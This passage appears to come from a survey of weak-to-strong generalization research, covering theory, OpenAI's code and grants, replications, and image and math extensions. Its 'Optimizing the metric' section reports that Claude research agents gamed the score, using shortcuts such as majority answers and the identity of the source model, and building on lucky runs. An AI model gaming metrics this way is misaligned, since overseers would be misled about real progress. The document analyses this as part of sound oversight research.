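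Suppose a supervisor recognizes unsafe code only by the name of a notorious function, while the student can also follow how untrusted data moves through a program. When a program has both signs, the supervisor labels it correctly, and the student can learn from that label that the dangerous data flow also means "unsafe". The student can then recognize unsafe programs that don't contain the function's name. The supervisor could only guess at those programs, so the student would have learned little from its labels for them.

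The group tested this on language models, with Qwen1.5 (0.5 billion parameters) supervising Llama 3 (8 billion) on 19 datasets. The researchers kept both models' pretrained parameters fixed and trained only linear probes. Real examples aren't labeled as easy or hard, so they used an algorithm to estimate the categories. It classed an example as hard if the supervisor was unsure about it, and as overlapping if the supervisor was confident but the example resembled the hard ones. The researchers then varied the share of overlapping examples in the student's training data.

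Students generally improved as this share rose. Some came close to the strong ceiling when there were many overlapping examples, but students could do worse than their supervisors when there were too few or when identifying them was too noisy. This supports the theory, but replacing other examples with overlapping ones may also remove examples that the supervisor labels badly, so part of the improvement could come from cleaner labels. In simulations, where the group knew which patterns each example contained, the gains came mainly from examples with only the hard pattern, as the theory predicts.

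Shin and colleagues concluded that anyone who wants more weak-to-strong generalization should focus on finding the right data rather than on training methods. For human supervision, this would mean collecting cases that people can judge by simple signs but that also contain the subtler signs a superhuman model needs to learn. It isn't obvious how people would recognize such cases if they can't see the subtler signs themselves.

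### Students that fit every label

In both Lang's and Charikar's theories, the student cannot easily reproduce its teacher's errors. Large neural networks, however, can often fit any set of labels on their training examples, including random ones. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2024) proved that a student can outperform its teacher even then. In benign overfitting, a model fits all its training labels, including the wrong ones, but is still accurate on new examples.

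One study used linear classifiers on artificial data with many more features than training examples. The weak and strong models saw related features, but the feature that determined the correct answer stood out more in the strong model's version. The weak model trained on a small number of correct labels and did barely better than guessing. It then labeled a much larger set of examples for the strong model, which fit all those labels exactly.

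The student's score on a new example has two parts: a signal from the feature that matters, and noise left over from fitting everything else. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal relative to the noise, the student's accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(\lambda).$$

The student's accuracy is 53% when $\lambda$ = 0.1, 75% when $\lambda$ = 1, and 97% when $\lambda$ = 10. The supervisor's labels contain only a little information about the right answer, but under suitable conditions, more labels increase $\lambda$. The student fits the errors by spreading small adjustments over a huge number of unimportant features, where they do little harm on new examples. As the data grow, the student's accuracy approaches 100% if it has enough weak labels and 50% if it has too few.

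This result is compatible with Charikar's theorem, which guarantees no gain when the student can express the supervisor's function exactly, because the two assume different amounts of data. Charikar's basic theorem assumes that the student finds the best match to its supervisor over all possible examples, whereas Wu and Sahai's student matches it only on the examples it was given. They expect a student with far more weak labels than features to begin imitating its supervisor. There can therefore be too few or too many labels, which is at least consistent with OpenAI's students improving and then getting worse during a single epoch.

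*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives a more general condition for the same effect. It divides a model's representation into principal directions, which determine how the model does on new examples, and the rest, which can be used to fit errors in the training labels with almost no harm. A student can fit every weak label and still generalize well as long as little of the weak labels' error lies along the student's principal directions.

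Wu and Sahai tested their predictions in simulations where the supervisor had only 50 correct labels. The students improved with more weak labels, but without the sudden jump from guessing to near-perfect accuracy that the theory describes for unlimited data. The main paper contains no tests on language models. It shows that a nearly useless supervisor can be enough in principle, but not that a GPT-2-level model or a human reviewer would be enough.

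### How far the theories apply to language models

Of these tests, Shin and colleagues' experiment with an 8-billion-parameter student is the closest to OpenAI's setup. Lang's group used a pretrained language model only to turn reviews into numbers, and their teacher was a rule about two words. Charikar's group obtained its main results on artificial and molecular data. None of these groups had access to a range of models like OpenAI's.

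The students also learned differently in the experiments by Charikar's, Lang's and Shin's groups, which kept the pretrained representation fixed and trained only a simple model on top of it. Wu and Sahai suggested why such results might carry over to full finetuning. If a network's parameters barely change during finetuning, it behaves approximately like a linear model with fixed features.

OpenAI's probe experiment suggests that this approximation leaves out an important effect, because finetuning on weak labels changed the representation and brought it closer to the correct concept. A theory with a fixed representation can explain why the student ignores some of its supervisor's errors, but not why training on labels that contain those errors makes the right answers easier to find.

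## The released code, the grants and the outside replications

Only experiments can show whether students outperform their supervisors on models other than OpenAI's, so OpenAI tried to get other people to run them. It released code and opened a $10 million grant program on December 14, 2023, the day it published the paper. Burns and colleagues wrote that the code was meant to make it easy to start, and that they were especially keen to support research related to weak-to-strong generalization.

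### The code

Five of the paper's authors wrote the repository. Its main part, which Burns and colleagues call a re-implementation, is a new version of the experiment for yes-or-no tasks that runs on models anyone can download. The plotting notebook lists the four sizes of GPT-2 and three models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 1.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Users can choose among several of the paper's losses, including the confidence loss. A separate directory contains the image experiment, in which AlexNet supervises the DINO models.

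The main script takes a list of models ordered by size and first trains each one on correct labels. It then trains each model on the labels produced by every smaller model and by the model of its own size. For all seven models, that makes 7 training runs with correct labels and 28 with weak ones. Each model trained on correct labels serves both as a supervisor for larger models and as the ceiling for its own size. OpenAI's first version of the script trained three models for every pair, so the same sweep would have taken 84 runs instead of 35.

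OpenAI warns at the top of the README, the repository's instruction file, that the code is not well tested and does not use the paper's exact settings. In OpenAI's experience, the code gives qualitatively similar results if the models differ greatly in size and the user averages over several random seeds. The repository shows the expected results as charts, without target numbers, so OpenAI promises outsiders only curves of roughly the same shape. OpenAI mentions two datasets in the README, but the repository has charts for five: product reviews, science questions, two reading comprehension tests, and Anthropic's public dataset of preferences between assistant replies.

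The plotting notebook calculates the performance gap recovered (PGR) and leaves out every pair in which the supervisor beat the ceiling model, where the metric makes no sense. This creates a bias when the two models are about equally good. Suppose both would average 70% over many runs. If by chance the supervisor scores 71% and the ceiling model 70%, the notebook drops the pair. If the supervisor scores 69% instead, the pair stays, and a student that scores 70% gets a PGR of 100%. The notebook reports the median PGR, but that doesn't remove the bias.

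Such pairs are common among open models. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) used Mistral-7B to supervise Llama 3 8B on four tasks. It gives no PGR for two of them because the supervisor already scored higher than the ceiling model. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Mistral scored 89.4% and the ceiling model 89.1%. On a third task, grade-school mathematics, the gap was only one point.

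Other researchers adopted OpenAI's default settings along with its code. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes experiments with the repository's defaults, in which GPT-2 and the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model supervised the 14-billion-parameter one. OpenAI had said that these defaults differ from the original paper's settings, so later studies that use them are easier to compare with each other than with the original.

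### What outsiders could check

Burns had told researchers that the experiment needed little computing power or setup, and this was true. One newcomer rented a single graphics card with 48 GB of memory, changed one line of code that no longer worked with current software libraries, and trained the two smallest GPT-2 models with one command. The accuracies were:

| Model | Labels it trained on | Accuracy |
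|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Correct | 65.0% |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2's | 65.2% |
| GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2's | 65.5% |
| GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Medium's | 68.9% |
| GPT-2 Medium | Correct | 69.9% |

The larger model beat its supervisor by half a point of a 4.9-point gap, a PGR of about 10%. But a student the same size as the supervisor gained 0.2 points, and GPT-2 Medium lost a full point when it trained on its own labels, so half a point is too small to count as evidence of weak-to-strong generalization. The result doesn't contradict the paper, because OpenAI had recommended a large difference in size and several seeds, and this was a single run with neighboring sizes.

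Outsiders could test the basic effect, see how it changed with the size of open models, and try new training methods. They could not repeat the experiments on the GPT-4 family, because OpenAI did not release those models. So they could not check the paper's most striking result, a rise in median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, which came from the pair of models with the widest gap in compute. The ChatGPT preference data is also proprietary. Researchers can use Anthropic's public preference data instead, but different labelers judged different replies, so a better result on it wouldn't show that OpenAI's was wrong.

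The paper's charts identify the language datasets only by number, so an outsider who gets a poor result on science questions, for example, can't check whether OpenAI had the same problem. The repository also has no code for the chess puzzles. The puzzles are public, but anyone who wants to test bootstrapping on them has to write the code and find base models trained on enough chess.

### The grants

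In his talk a few days before the release, Burns promised $7 million in grants and more than $2 million in prizes for the best work on the paper over the following year. OpenAI later dropped the prizes, which would have rewarded work on weak-to-strong generalization, and moved the money into the grant program, which was open to research on superhuman AI in general.

OpenAI ran the program in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. OpenAI set an application deadline of February 18, 2024, and promised to respond within four weeks of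 it.

Weak-to-strong generalization was first on the list of topics. The others included interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), scalable oversight, honesty, resistance to adversarial inputs, and whether the reasoning a model writes down reflects how it reached its answer.

OpenAI received about 2,700 proposals and funded 50 of them, according to the University of Virginia. That 1.9% acceptance rate agrees with the "below 2%" given in the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024). If OpenAI spent the full $10 million on these 50 projects, the average award was $200,000. Giving every applicant the minimum grant would have cost $270 million, so the program lacked money rather than interested researchers.

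Virginia's award, also $200,000, went to the computer scientist Yu Meng for a project close to the paper's subject. He planned to study how models can learn from incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistently labeled data, and to compare training data made by people with training data made by AI. Oxford's award funded a doctoral student, Constantin Venhoff, to work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to trace a model's internal reasoning. Oxford announced the award in November 2024, six months after OpenAI dissolved the team that started the program.

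### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI's interpretability team ran a much larger test than the newcomer's, using code based partly on OpenAI's. The supervisor was Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was Llama 3 with 8 billion. Unlike OpenAI's models, these come from different companies and so learned from different text. The team used OpenAI's language datasets and two others, 25 in all, counting two versions of one science dataset separately. Every model was almost perfect on four of them, which left 21.

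The team split each dataset into four parts. It trained the supervisor on the first, which had correct labels, and then used the supervisor to label the second and third. The student trained on the second. The team used the third to check how well the student matched the supervisor and to decide when to stop training. Only the fourth, the test set, had correct labels for grading. The decision to stop therefore didn't rely on correct answers, whereas OpenAI's tests of perfectly timed stopping did.

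PGR was above zero on all 21 datasets, though EleutherAI's charts show that it varied widely. The positive results are good evidence that the basic effect is not peculiar to OpenAI's models. The experiment wasn't strictly a test of naive finetuning, because EleutherAI used a version of the confidence loss by default, but a direct comparison showed that the extra term made little difference.

EleutherAI then tried to improve on the basic result. The team borrowed an idea from statistics to decide what to try. The labels fit the supervisor's crude rules better than they fit the truth, but a pretrained student starts out more inclined toward the truth, in the way that a person with firm prior beliefs needs a lot of evidence to abandon them. A method that keeps the student closer to those beliefs might therefore make it more accurate. The team tried seven kinds of change:

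| Change | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Student-to-student training | The student relabels its training data and a fresh copy trains on the new labels | No consistent gain after two rounds |
| Confidence loss | Mixes the weak label with the student's own yes or no, in equal parts | Better than the ordinary loss on 16 of 21 datasets |
| Entropy loss | Rewards the student for moving its probabilities away from 50% | Not convincingly better |
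| Confidence window | Trains only on examples about which the student is unsure | Not convincingly better |
| Probe in place of the student | Trains a simple classifier on the unchanged student's activations | Poor on many datasets, better on a few |
| Filtering | Drops about 10% of the examples, those where a probe disagrees most with the weak label | Worse than the basic setup |
| Relabeling | Trains the student on a probe's answers instead of the supervisor's | Worse than the basic setup |

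Student-to-student training should limit the damage from imitation. If the first student is better than the supervisor, a second student that copies it perfectly is no worse than the first, and one that copies it imperfectly might improve again. But each round weakens the connection to the original labels. EleutherAI pointed out that after many rounds the students might settle on whatever pattern they learn most naturally, even if it is unrelated to the task.

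The confidence window has a similar purpose. If the student already assigns 95% probability to an answer, the weak label no longer counts for that example, so it can't push the student toward a different answer. The team set the confidence threshold at the median confidence of the weak labels.

One kind of probe was the simple linear classifier that OpenAI had also used. The other found the 50 training examples with the most similar activations and predicted from their weak labels. Both used activations from the middle layer of Llama 3 before any finetuning, and other layers and settings worked no better. One possible reason for the poor results is the lack of finetuning. In OpenAI's own probe experiment, finetuning on weak labels made the correct answers easier to find in the activations.

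Only the confidence loss came close to a positive result. Tests of its average and typical gains gave p-values (the probability that chance alone would produce results at least this good) of 0.135 and 0.079, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence is stronger if only wins and losses are counted. The loss won 16 of 21 comparisons, and a fair coin would give at least 16 heads in 21 throws only 1.3% of the time. These figures suggest that the loss often helps a little and occasionally hurts by a larger amount. But the team was comparing several methods, so one of them was fairly likely to look good by chance, and some of the datasets resemble each other, so the comparisons are not fully independent.

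The confidence loss also had little effect in OpenAI's results for model pairs comparable to EleutherAI's. EleutherAI estimated where its models would fall in OpenAI's charts by assuming that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that pretraining compute grows with the square of a model's size. By that estimate, Llama 3 8B had about 1/60,000 of GPT-4's compute and about 250 times as much as its supervisor, while OpenAI's widest gap between supervisor and student was a factor of ten million. The replication therefore supports the basic finding but doesn't test the confidence loss, the paper's best remedy, at the wide gaps where it is supposed to work.

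EleutherAI concluded that the ordinary method might already draw out nearly all of the student's knowledge of these tasks. I wouldn't go that far, because many students still scored below their ceilings, so better labels did get more out of the same model. Seven kinds of change failed, but most of them rely in some way on the student's initial inclinations, so methods that work differently might still succeed.

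### What Claude's search found

In 2026, Wen and colleagues used almost the same supervisor in Anthropic's search for such methods. Theirs was the chat version of Qwen1.5 0.5B, and the student was the newer Qwen3-4B-Base. A finetuning run with this pair took less than two hours. The Claude agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences, compared with 0.23 for the two researchers.

Those two numbers come from an uneven contest. The researchers only tuned four published methods: training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, drawing labels from the strong model, and training the strong model to write critiques that help the weak one judge. The agents received these methods as working code and were free to invent new ones. They also spent 800 hours on the search, while two people working eight hours a day for seven days would have put in about 112. Anthropic's result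 shows that a large, cheap search can reach much better scores than a week of tuning, but it doesn't show that Claude is a better researcher than people trying to invent new methods.

The agents' results depended heavily on their starting instructions. Anthropic gave each agent a different and deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much each training example counts. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and reached just under three times the human score. Making them propose, plan and then code in a fixed order also worsened their results, because it kept them from running a quick, small test before committing to a full experiment.

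Wen and colleagues described five of the agents' methods in detail:

| Method | PGR on chat preferences | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency probe with random search | 0.93 | Finds judgments inside the strong model that stay consistent when the two replies change places |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | Estimates how reliable each weak label is and combines it with the strong model's own opinion |
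| Overlap density | 0.75 | Keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the strong model's view of the data |
| Two-stage curriculum | 0.68 | Trains on the most confident half of the labels first, then gently on all of them |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Softens the labels of examples from which a trial model learned little |

The highest-scoring of these begins with the consistency method Burns developed before joining OpenAI. A probe searches for a direction in the strong model's activations that gives opposite results when the two replies are swapped. The weak labels determine which end of that direction means "better". A short round of finetuning then gives more weight to examples where the probe and the weak label agree. The rest of the training uses no labels. It makes small random changes to the student and moves toward those that make its answers more confident and consistent.

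Let $p$ be the probability the student gives to the first reply, and $p'$ the probability it gives to whichever reply comes first after they change places. The score for one example is

$$\big(1 - |p - (1 - p')|\big)\cdot|2p - 1|.$$

A student that gives reply A a 90% probability when A comes first, and reply B 20% when B comes first, scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A student that gives 90% to whichever reply comes first scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. But a student that confidently and consistently prefers the worse reply scores as well as one that prefers the better reply, so the short round of training on weak labels has to steer the student toward the better reply beforehand. The method also relies on preference data coming in pairs. A question such as whether a program is safe has no second reply to swap with, so someone would first have to construct an equivalent.

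The EM posterior method is an application of Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model, before any finetuning, thinks there is an 80% chance that reply A is better, while the weak label favors B. Suppose also that the supervisor picks B 60% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is. The probability that A is better is then

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 73\%,$$

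so the student trains toward A despite the label. If the strong model had no opinion and started at 50%, the result would be 40%, and the student would train toward B as the supervisor wanted.

The same arithmetic explains why the method failed on Claude Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues asked the larger model to choose between two replies with a single letter, and its preferences were too close to 50% for the method to correct many of the weak labels. One of the two methods that the researchers applied to other tasks had a similar weakness. It relied on the student's judgments before finetuning, and it failed on code because those judgments were much worse there than on mathematics.

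Anthropic's two accounts differ on which method it used in its production test on Sonnet 4. The summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as the EM posterior, with a PGR of 0.78. The method that reached 0.97 has apparently not been tested at that scale, so its value there is unknown.

Wen and colleagues gave overlap density as an example of an "alien" idea, one that people might not have thought of. But Shin and colleagues had published a theory of overlap density in December 2024 and used it to select training data for the same purpose. Claude calculated it differently and may have arrived at the name independently, but it could also have known the paper. The two-stage curriculum is more conventional. It adds a second stage to training on confident labels, one of the four methods the researchers had tuned by hand, and it scored about three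 times their best score. Either the order of training matters a lot on this dataset, or a few more weeks of human tuning would have closed much of the gap.

### Optimizing the metric

EleutherAI and Anthropic used similar models but came to nearly opposite conclusions about how much room for improvement there is, partly because their tasks differed. Anthropic selected tasks on which simple methods recovered only about a fifth of the gap, so there was more to gain. The two also judged success differently. EleutherAI tested whether any fixed method helps across 21 datasets and found none that clearly did, while Anthropic tested how high PGR can go on one dataset when the searcher sees the score after every attempt.

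Agents that can see their test scores can select attempts that scored well by luck. Suppose the test set has 1,000 examples, the student is right 70% of the time, and the performance gap is 20 points. Chance would typically move the measured accuracy by about 1.4 points, and so PGR by about 0.07. The luckiest of 100 equally good, independent attempts would score about 0.18 too high. That could raise a PGR of 0.23 to 0.41, but not to 0.97. The effect is smaller when attempts are graded on the same test set, because they share some of the same chance errors, but some agents increased it by using the luckiest model to train the next one.

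Shortcuts are also harder to detect than luck. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and told the student to accept that answer. On the coding task, agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which of those models tended to be right. Both tricks raise PGR without using the supervisor's labels or anything the strong student has learned, so they don't help anyone supervise a smarter system.

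Wen and colleagues had set aside harder or different problems to catch such methods, but the shortcuts also worked on those because the new problems had the same patterns. Limiting agents' submissions helped only when the limit was about 10 in hundreds of hours. The researchers therefore ran the search on chat preferences, where they considered cheating hardest, and kept mathematics and coding for testing the finished ideas. They recommend searching on several datasets at once and then testing the results on entirely new ones.

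PGR can also exceed 1, so an agent that treats the ceiling as the maximum would stop improving a student that could still get better. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports a PGR of 120.5% on grade-school mathematics, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 supervising the 70-billion one. The student solved 81.5% of the problems, and the other published figures imply that the ceiling model solved about 80.4%.

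When the researchers applied the agents' best method to mathematics and coding, they adjusted its settings for each task, and choosing settings by PGR requires correct labels. Anthropic hopes to find supervision methods on tasks with known answers and then use them on tasks that are hard to grade, such as judging whether a research project is well planned. On those tasks, a method would have to work the first time, and nobody could measure its PGR.

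In a follow-up experiment, Anthropic moved its automated research to other measures. It had Claude train models to do better on several public benchmarks for common alignment failures, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions).

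## How academic groups extended the setup in 2024

In 2024, researchers outside OpenAI began to change parts of the experiment. They replaced language models with image classifiers, used several supervisors instead of one, and asked for worked solutions to mathematics problems instead of yes-or-no answers. In related work, researchers trained models on correct answers to easy questions, rather than on a supervisor's partly wrong labels, and tested them on hard questions.

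### Image classifiers

Image models take little compute to train, and OpenAI had already released code for an image experiment in which AlexNet supervised the DINO models. Researchers at Huawei and the University of Sydney tested many more networks and datasets in *Vision Superalignment* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) and proposed a new version of the auxiliary confidence loss.

In OpenAI's loss, the proportions of weak label and student's own prediction are the same for every example after the warm-up. Guo and colleagues wanted them to depend on the image, so that the student would rely on itself when it was confident and on the supervisor when it wasn't. Let $p_s$ be the probability that the student gives to its own first choice, and $p_w$ the probability that the student gives to the supervisor's choice. The weight on the student's prediction, which the paper writes with exponentials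 of cross-entropies, simplifies to

$$\beta = \frac{p_w}{p_w + p_s}.$$

When the two models choose the same category, $\beta$ is 0.5. If the student gives "wolf" 80% and "husky" 10%, and the supervisor chose "husky", then $\beta$ = 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The supervisor's label therefore gets 89% of the weight even though the student has high confidence in a different label, which is the reverse of the method's stated aim. Either the code differs from the printed formula, or the paper is wrong about what causes the method's gains.

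In most of the paper's tests, the student also trains on correct labels, so they are not weak-to-strong generalization in OpenAI's sense. On ImageNet, for example, a vision transformer pretrained on unlabeled images reached 83.53% accuracy when finetuned on correct labels alone, and 83.86% when finetuned on both correct labels and the predictions of a weaker network, ResNet50. The paper's claim that weak supervision can beat finetuning a strong model on the whole dataset is based on such results.

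A smaller set of experiments used only the supervisor's predictions. The table shows three of them, including two on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 categories. "Distillation" here is close to naive finetuning, since the student just learns to match the supervisor's probabilities.

| Supervisor → student | Supervisor | Distillation | OpenAI's confidence loss | Adaptive loss | Student with correct labels |
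|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet-V1 → ResNet32×4 (CIFAR-100) | 72.40% | 77.92% | 78.25% | 78.48% | 79.90% |
| MobileNet-V2 → ResNet50 (CIFAR-100) | 66.85% | 73.32% | 74.48% | 74.67% | 80.43% |
| ResNet50 → vision transformer (ImageNet) | 80.36% | 82.32% | 82.38% | 82.51% | 83.53% |

The adaptive loss recovers 81%, 58% and 68% of the gap in these three cases, while distillation recovers 74%, 48% and 62%, so the basic effect also occurs with images. But the adaptive loss beats OpenAI's by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, and every student falls short of the same network trained on correct labels.

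Neither version of the confidence loss held up well in a later test. Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, used ordinary image networks to supervise CLIP, a model that learned from web images and their captions. They used DomainNet, a dataset that shows the same 345 kinds of object in six styles, including photographs, sketches and quick doodles. In the comparison below, the first three methods train only a linear classifier on CLIP's image features:

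| Style | Supervisor | Distillation | OpenAI's confidence loss | Adaptive loss | Class prototypes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infographics | 31.71% | 35.78% | 18.37% | 33.78% | 46.14% | 50.84% |
| Doodles | 46.70% | 48.15% | 30.59% | 47.80% | 47.96% | 49.92% |
| Sketches | 52.26% | 59.88% | 56.79% | 60.18% | 64.01% | 66.64% |
| Average of all six styles | 58.47% | 61.07% | 54.01% | 60.69% | 64.74% | 66.54% |

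On infographics and doodles, OpenAI's loss left the student more than 13 points below its supervisor. CLIP is poor at recognizing doodles without further training, so reinforcing its guesses would do harm. The paper doesn't explain the result on infographics. On OfficeHome, which contains everyday objects, the same loss beat distillation by more than a point. Someone supervising a model without correct labels would not know whether the loss was helping or hurting.

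Li and colleagues' own method represents each category with a class prototype, a list of numbers that starts as CLIP's encoding of a phrase such as "a photo of a cat". CLIP assigns an image to the category whose prototype most resembles its encoding of the image, and training shifts the prototypes until the resulting probabilities match the supervisor's. This applies the elicitation idea directly, because the student starts with CLIP's existing concept of a cat and the weak labels only adjust it. The method recovers about three quarters of the average gap. But CLIP can classify images with the starting prototypes alone, and the main results don't include that baseline, so they don't show how much the weak labels contributed.

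### Several supervisors

People supervising a superhuman system could divide the work, with doctors judging medical answers and programmers judging code. Liu and Alahi (2024) built a version of this for images in *Co-Supervised Learning*. They were worried about wide gaps in ability between the supervisor and the student. When they weakened an AlexNet supervisor by varying how long they trained its classifier, the performance gap recovered (PGR) fell steadily as the supervisor's accuracy dropped.

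One 2024 study divided ImageNet's 1,000 categories among two, four or eight copies of AlexNet, which served as specialist teachers for a DINOv2 student. With eight teachers, each covered 125 categories. Choosing the right specialist for a photograph is difficult because it requires already knowing roughly what the photograph shows.

Liu and Alahi use the student's own predictions to choose its teachers. The student first trains on the labels of a single generalist. For each photograph, the method then picks the specialist whose prediction is closest to the student's, trains the student on that specialist's labels, and repeats the process with narrower specialists. The student's prediction only has to be in the right general area. If the student mistakes a husky for a wolf, for example, its prediction still leads to a specialist that covers both dogs and wolves, which may give the correct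 label.

Sometimes no specialist gives the right answer, so the method also discards suspicious labels. It trains a separate student for each specialist and drops a label if that student's predictions differ too much from either the specialist's or the general student's. The test is lenient, based on the top three categories, because a strict one would discard the labels that could correct the student.

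When someone who knew the right answer chose the specialist, each doubling of the number of specialists raised the accuracy of their labels by more than 5 points. The student's choices produced about two thirds of this gain. Part of the gain comes from the choice rather than the specialists' expertise, because choosing the right one of eight specialists narrows 1,000 categories to 125, which makes labeling much easier. In the actual method, the student makes this choice, so it is partly correcting its own supervision.

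With eight specialists and the filter, PGR on ImageNet rose by more than 15%, apparently percentage points. The DomainNet tests are better evidence for specialization, because each of the six specialists there handled one style and had to distinguish all 345 categories. PGR on DomainNet rose by 17% when the weak labels were definite categories and 14% when they were probabilities.

The method assumes that specialists' areas don't overlap and together cover the whole task. The second assumption is doubtful for overseeing a superhuman system, which may produce work outside every specialist's area. Liu and Alahi acknowledged that they had tested the method only on image recognition. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) used an adapted version of their method as a baseline, alongside the adaptive loss and a Bayesian method with several supervisors. Its experiments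 cover text as well as images, with language models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters supervising models of 7 to 8 billion.

A less resource-intensive alternative is to query one supervisor several times. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* gives the supervisor each question in several wordings and uses entropy to measure how much the answers vary. The entropy is 0.47 bits if nine of ten answers are "yes" and 1 bit if they split evenly. The student then either skips the questions with unstable answers or trains with less weight on labels that seem unreliable.

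The procedure doesn't need correct labels and could also be used with human reviewers. It should catch answers that depend on the wording of the question, but not mistakes that the supervisor makes under every wording, which are the ones a student learns most easily. The paper reports improvements over baseline methods on four datasets.

### Worked solutions

Each task so far has a short list of possible answers. In mathematics, the supervisor writes out its reasoning step by step, so the student can copy a bad argument as well as a wrong answer. OpenAI's confidence loss is impractical for such open-ended answers.

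Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, used Llama 2 70B as the student and three smaller models as supervisors. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, each supervisor trained on 7,000 problems with correct solutions and then wrote solutions to another 7,000 for the student. With the smallest supervisor, Gemma 2B, the results on test problems were:

| Training of Llama 2 70B | Accuracy on GSM8K |
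|---|---|
| None (Gemma 2B's own accuracy) | 25.2% |
| Naive finetuning on all of Gemma's solutions | 29.0% |
| Four of Gemma's solutions in the prompt, no finetuning | 56.5% |
| Finetuning on selected solutions (best version) | 60.1% |
| Preference training after a slightly weaker version (56.0%) | 64.5% |

Prompting Llama with four of Gemma's unchecked solutions worked almost twice as well as finetuning it on all 7,000. Llama could already solve many of these problems, and finetuning apparently trained it to solve them about as badly as Gemma did.

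In the selection step, Llama answers each question with weak examples in its prompt, and a solution goes into the training set only if both models reach the same final answer. This works better for open-ended problems than for yes-or-no questions, because two wrong numerical answers rarely match, while two wrong yes-or-no answers always do. Suppose Gemma is right 25% of the time and Llama 56%, independently. Both are then right on 14% of the problems and both wrong on 33%. If their wrong answers match one time in twenty, nearly 90% of the matching answers are correct.

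In practice, the models' errors are not independent because both models fail on hard problems. The filter also favors problems that Gemma can solve, so little can be learned from the rest.

The second stage uses those other problems. Yang and colleagues sampled several solutions per question from the improved student and treated the most frequent answer as correct if it was frequent enough. They then trained the student to prefer a solution with that answer to one without it. One of the two solutions always came from Gemma. In one question, John has five more than twice as many roommates as Bob, who has ten. Gemma's solution leaves out the doubling and gives 15, while the student usually answers 25, so the pair teaches the student to avoid that mistake.

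A control experiment suggests that the weak model's mistakes help improve accuracy. With Llama 2 7B as the supervisor, this stage raised accuracy from 62.6% to 66.2%. When both solutions in each pair came from the student, accuracy fell slightly, to 62.4%.

Prompting with four more carefully chosen examples reached 64.1% without any finetuning, about as good as the whole two-stage procedure. The paper points out that choosing good examples without knowing the answers is difficult, but much of the performance the procedure recovered could evidently be achieved by prompting alone.

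The results are weaker on harder problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the naively finetuned student scored 10.0%, below Gemma's 11.6%. Yang and colleagues concluded that naive finetuning is inadequate for complex reasoning, but the gap is only eight of the test's 500 problems and could be chance. Their full method reached 15% to 17% with one kind of preference training, while another kind made the students worse. On the two hardest levels, the best students outperformed the model trained on correct solutions.

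They also tried a setup closer to the future problem, using OlympicArena questions with no answers in the training set. The supervisor was Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, and the student was the base model Llama 3 70B. They chose this dataset because prompting alone already drew out most of what Llama 3 70B could do on GSM8K and MATH, and finetuning added little or made results worse. Of 313 test questions, the supervisor solved 37, the naive student 39, and the student trained with the full method 49, a gain of only ten questions over the naive student.

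### Correct labels on easy examples

In easy-to-hard generalization, human supervisors label only the cases they are sure of, rather than labeling everything and making mistakes, and hope that the model generalizes to harder cases. For example, a person who can't judge a million-line program may still be able to judge a short one with certainty.

Training on easy examples poses a different problem from training on weak labels. Weak labels cover the full range of examples, but some are wrong, so the student may learn the supervisor's errors. A student trained on easy examples has no errors to copy, but it never sees the hard examples, which are the ones that matter. It can go wrong by learning a rule that agrees with the correct one on every easy example but differs on the hard ones. The Alignment Research Center's thought experiment about the diamond in the vault poses this second problem,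 since the people in it label only situations they are sure about.

Burns and colleagues had tested easy-to-hard generalization in an appendix to the 2023 paper. They used chess puzzles from Lichess, which rates each puzzle's difficulty by treating every attempt as a game between the puzzle and the person. The team finetuned models on puzzles rated below cutoffs ranging from 800 to 1300, and counted puzzles rated 2000 or more as hard. Training on easy puzzles raised overall test accuracy, and often helped with puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher. On the hard puzzles, the finetuned models did no better than the same models without finetuning, and sometimes did slightly worse.

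The language datasets have no difficulty ratings, so the team defined difficulty by model size. If four models are ordered from smallest to largest and all but the second answer a question correctly, the question's difficulty is the size of the third, because it and every larger model get the question right. The team trained students on correct labels for questions below a given difficulty, with the same number of examples each time. Accuracy generally rose as the training set included harder questions. Large models trained on easy questions often did well, but the team concluded that easy-to-hard generalization is not trivial even when every label is correct.

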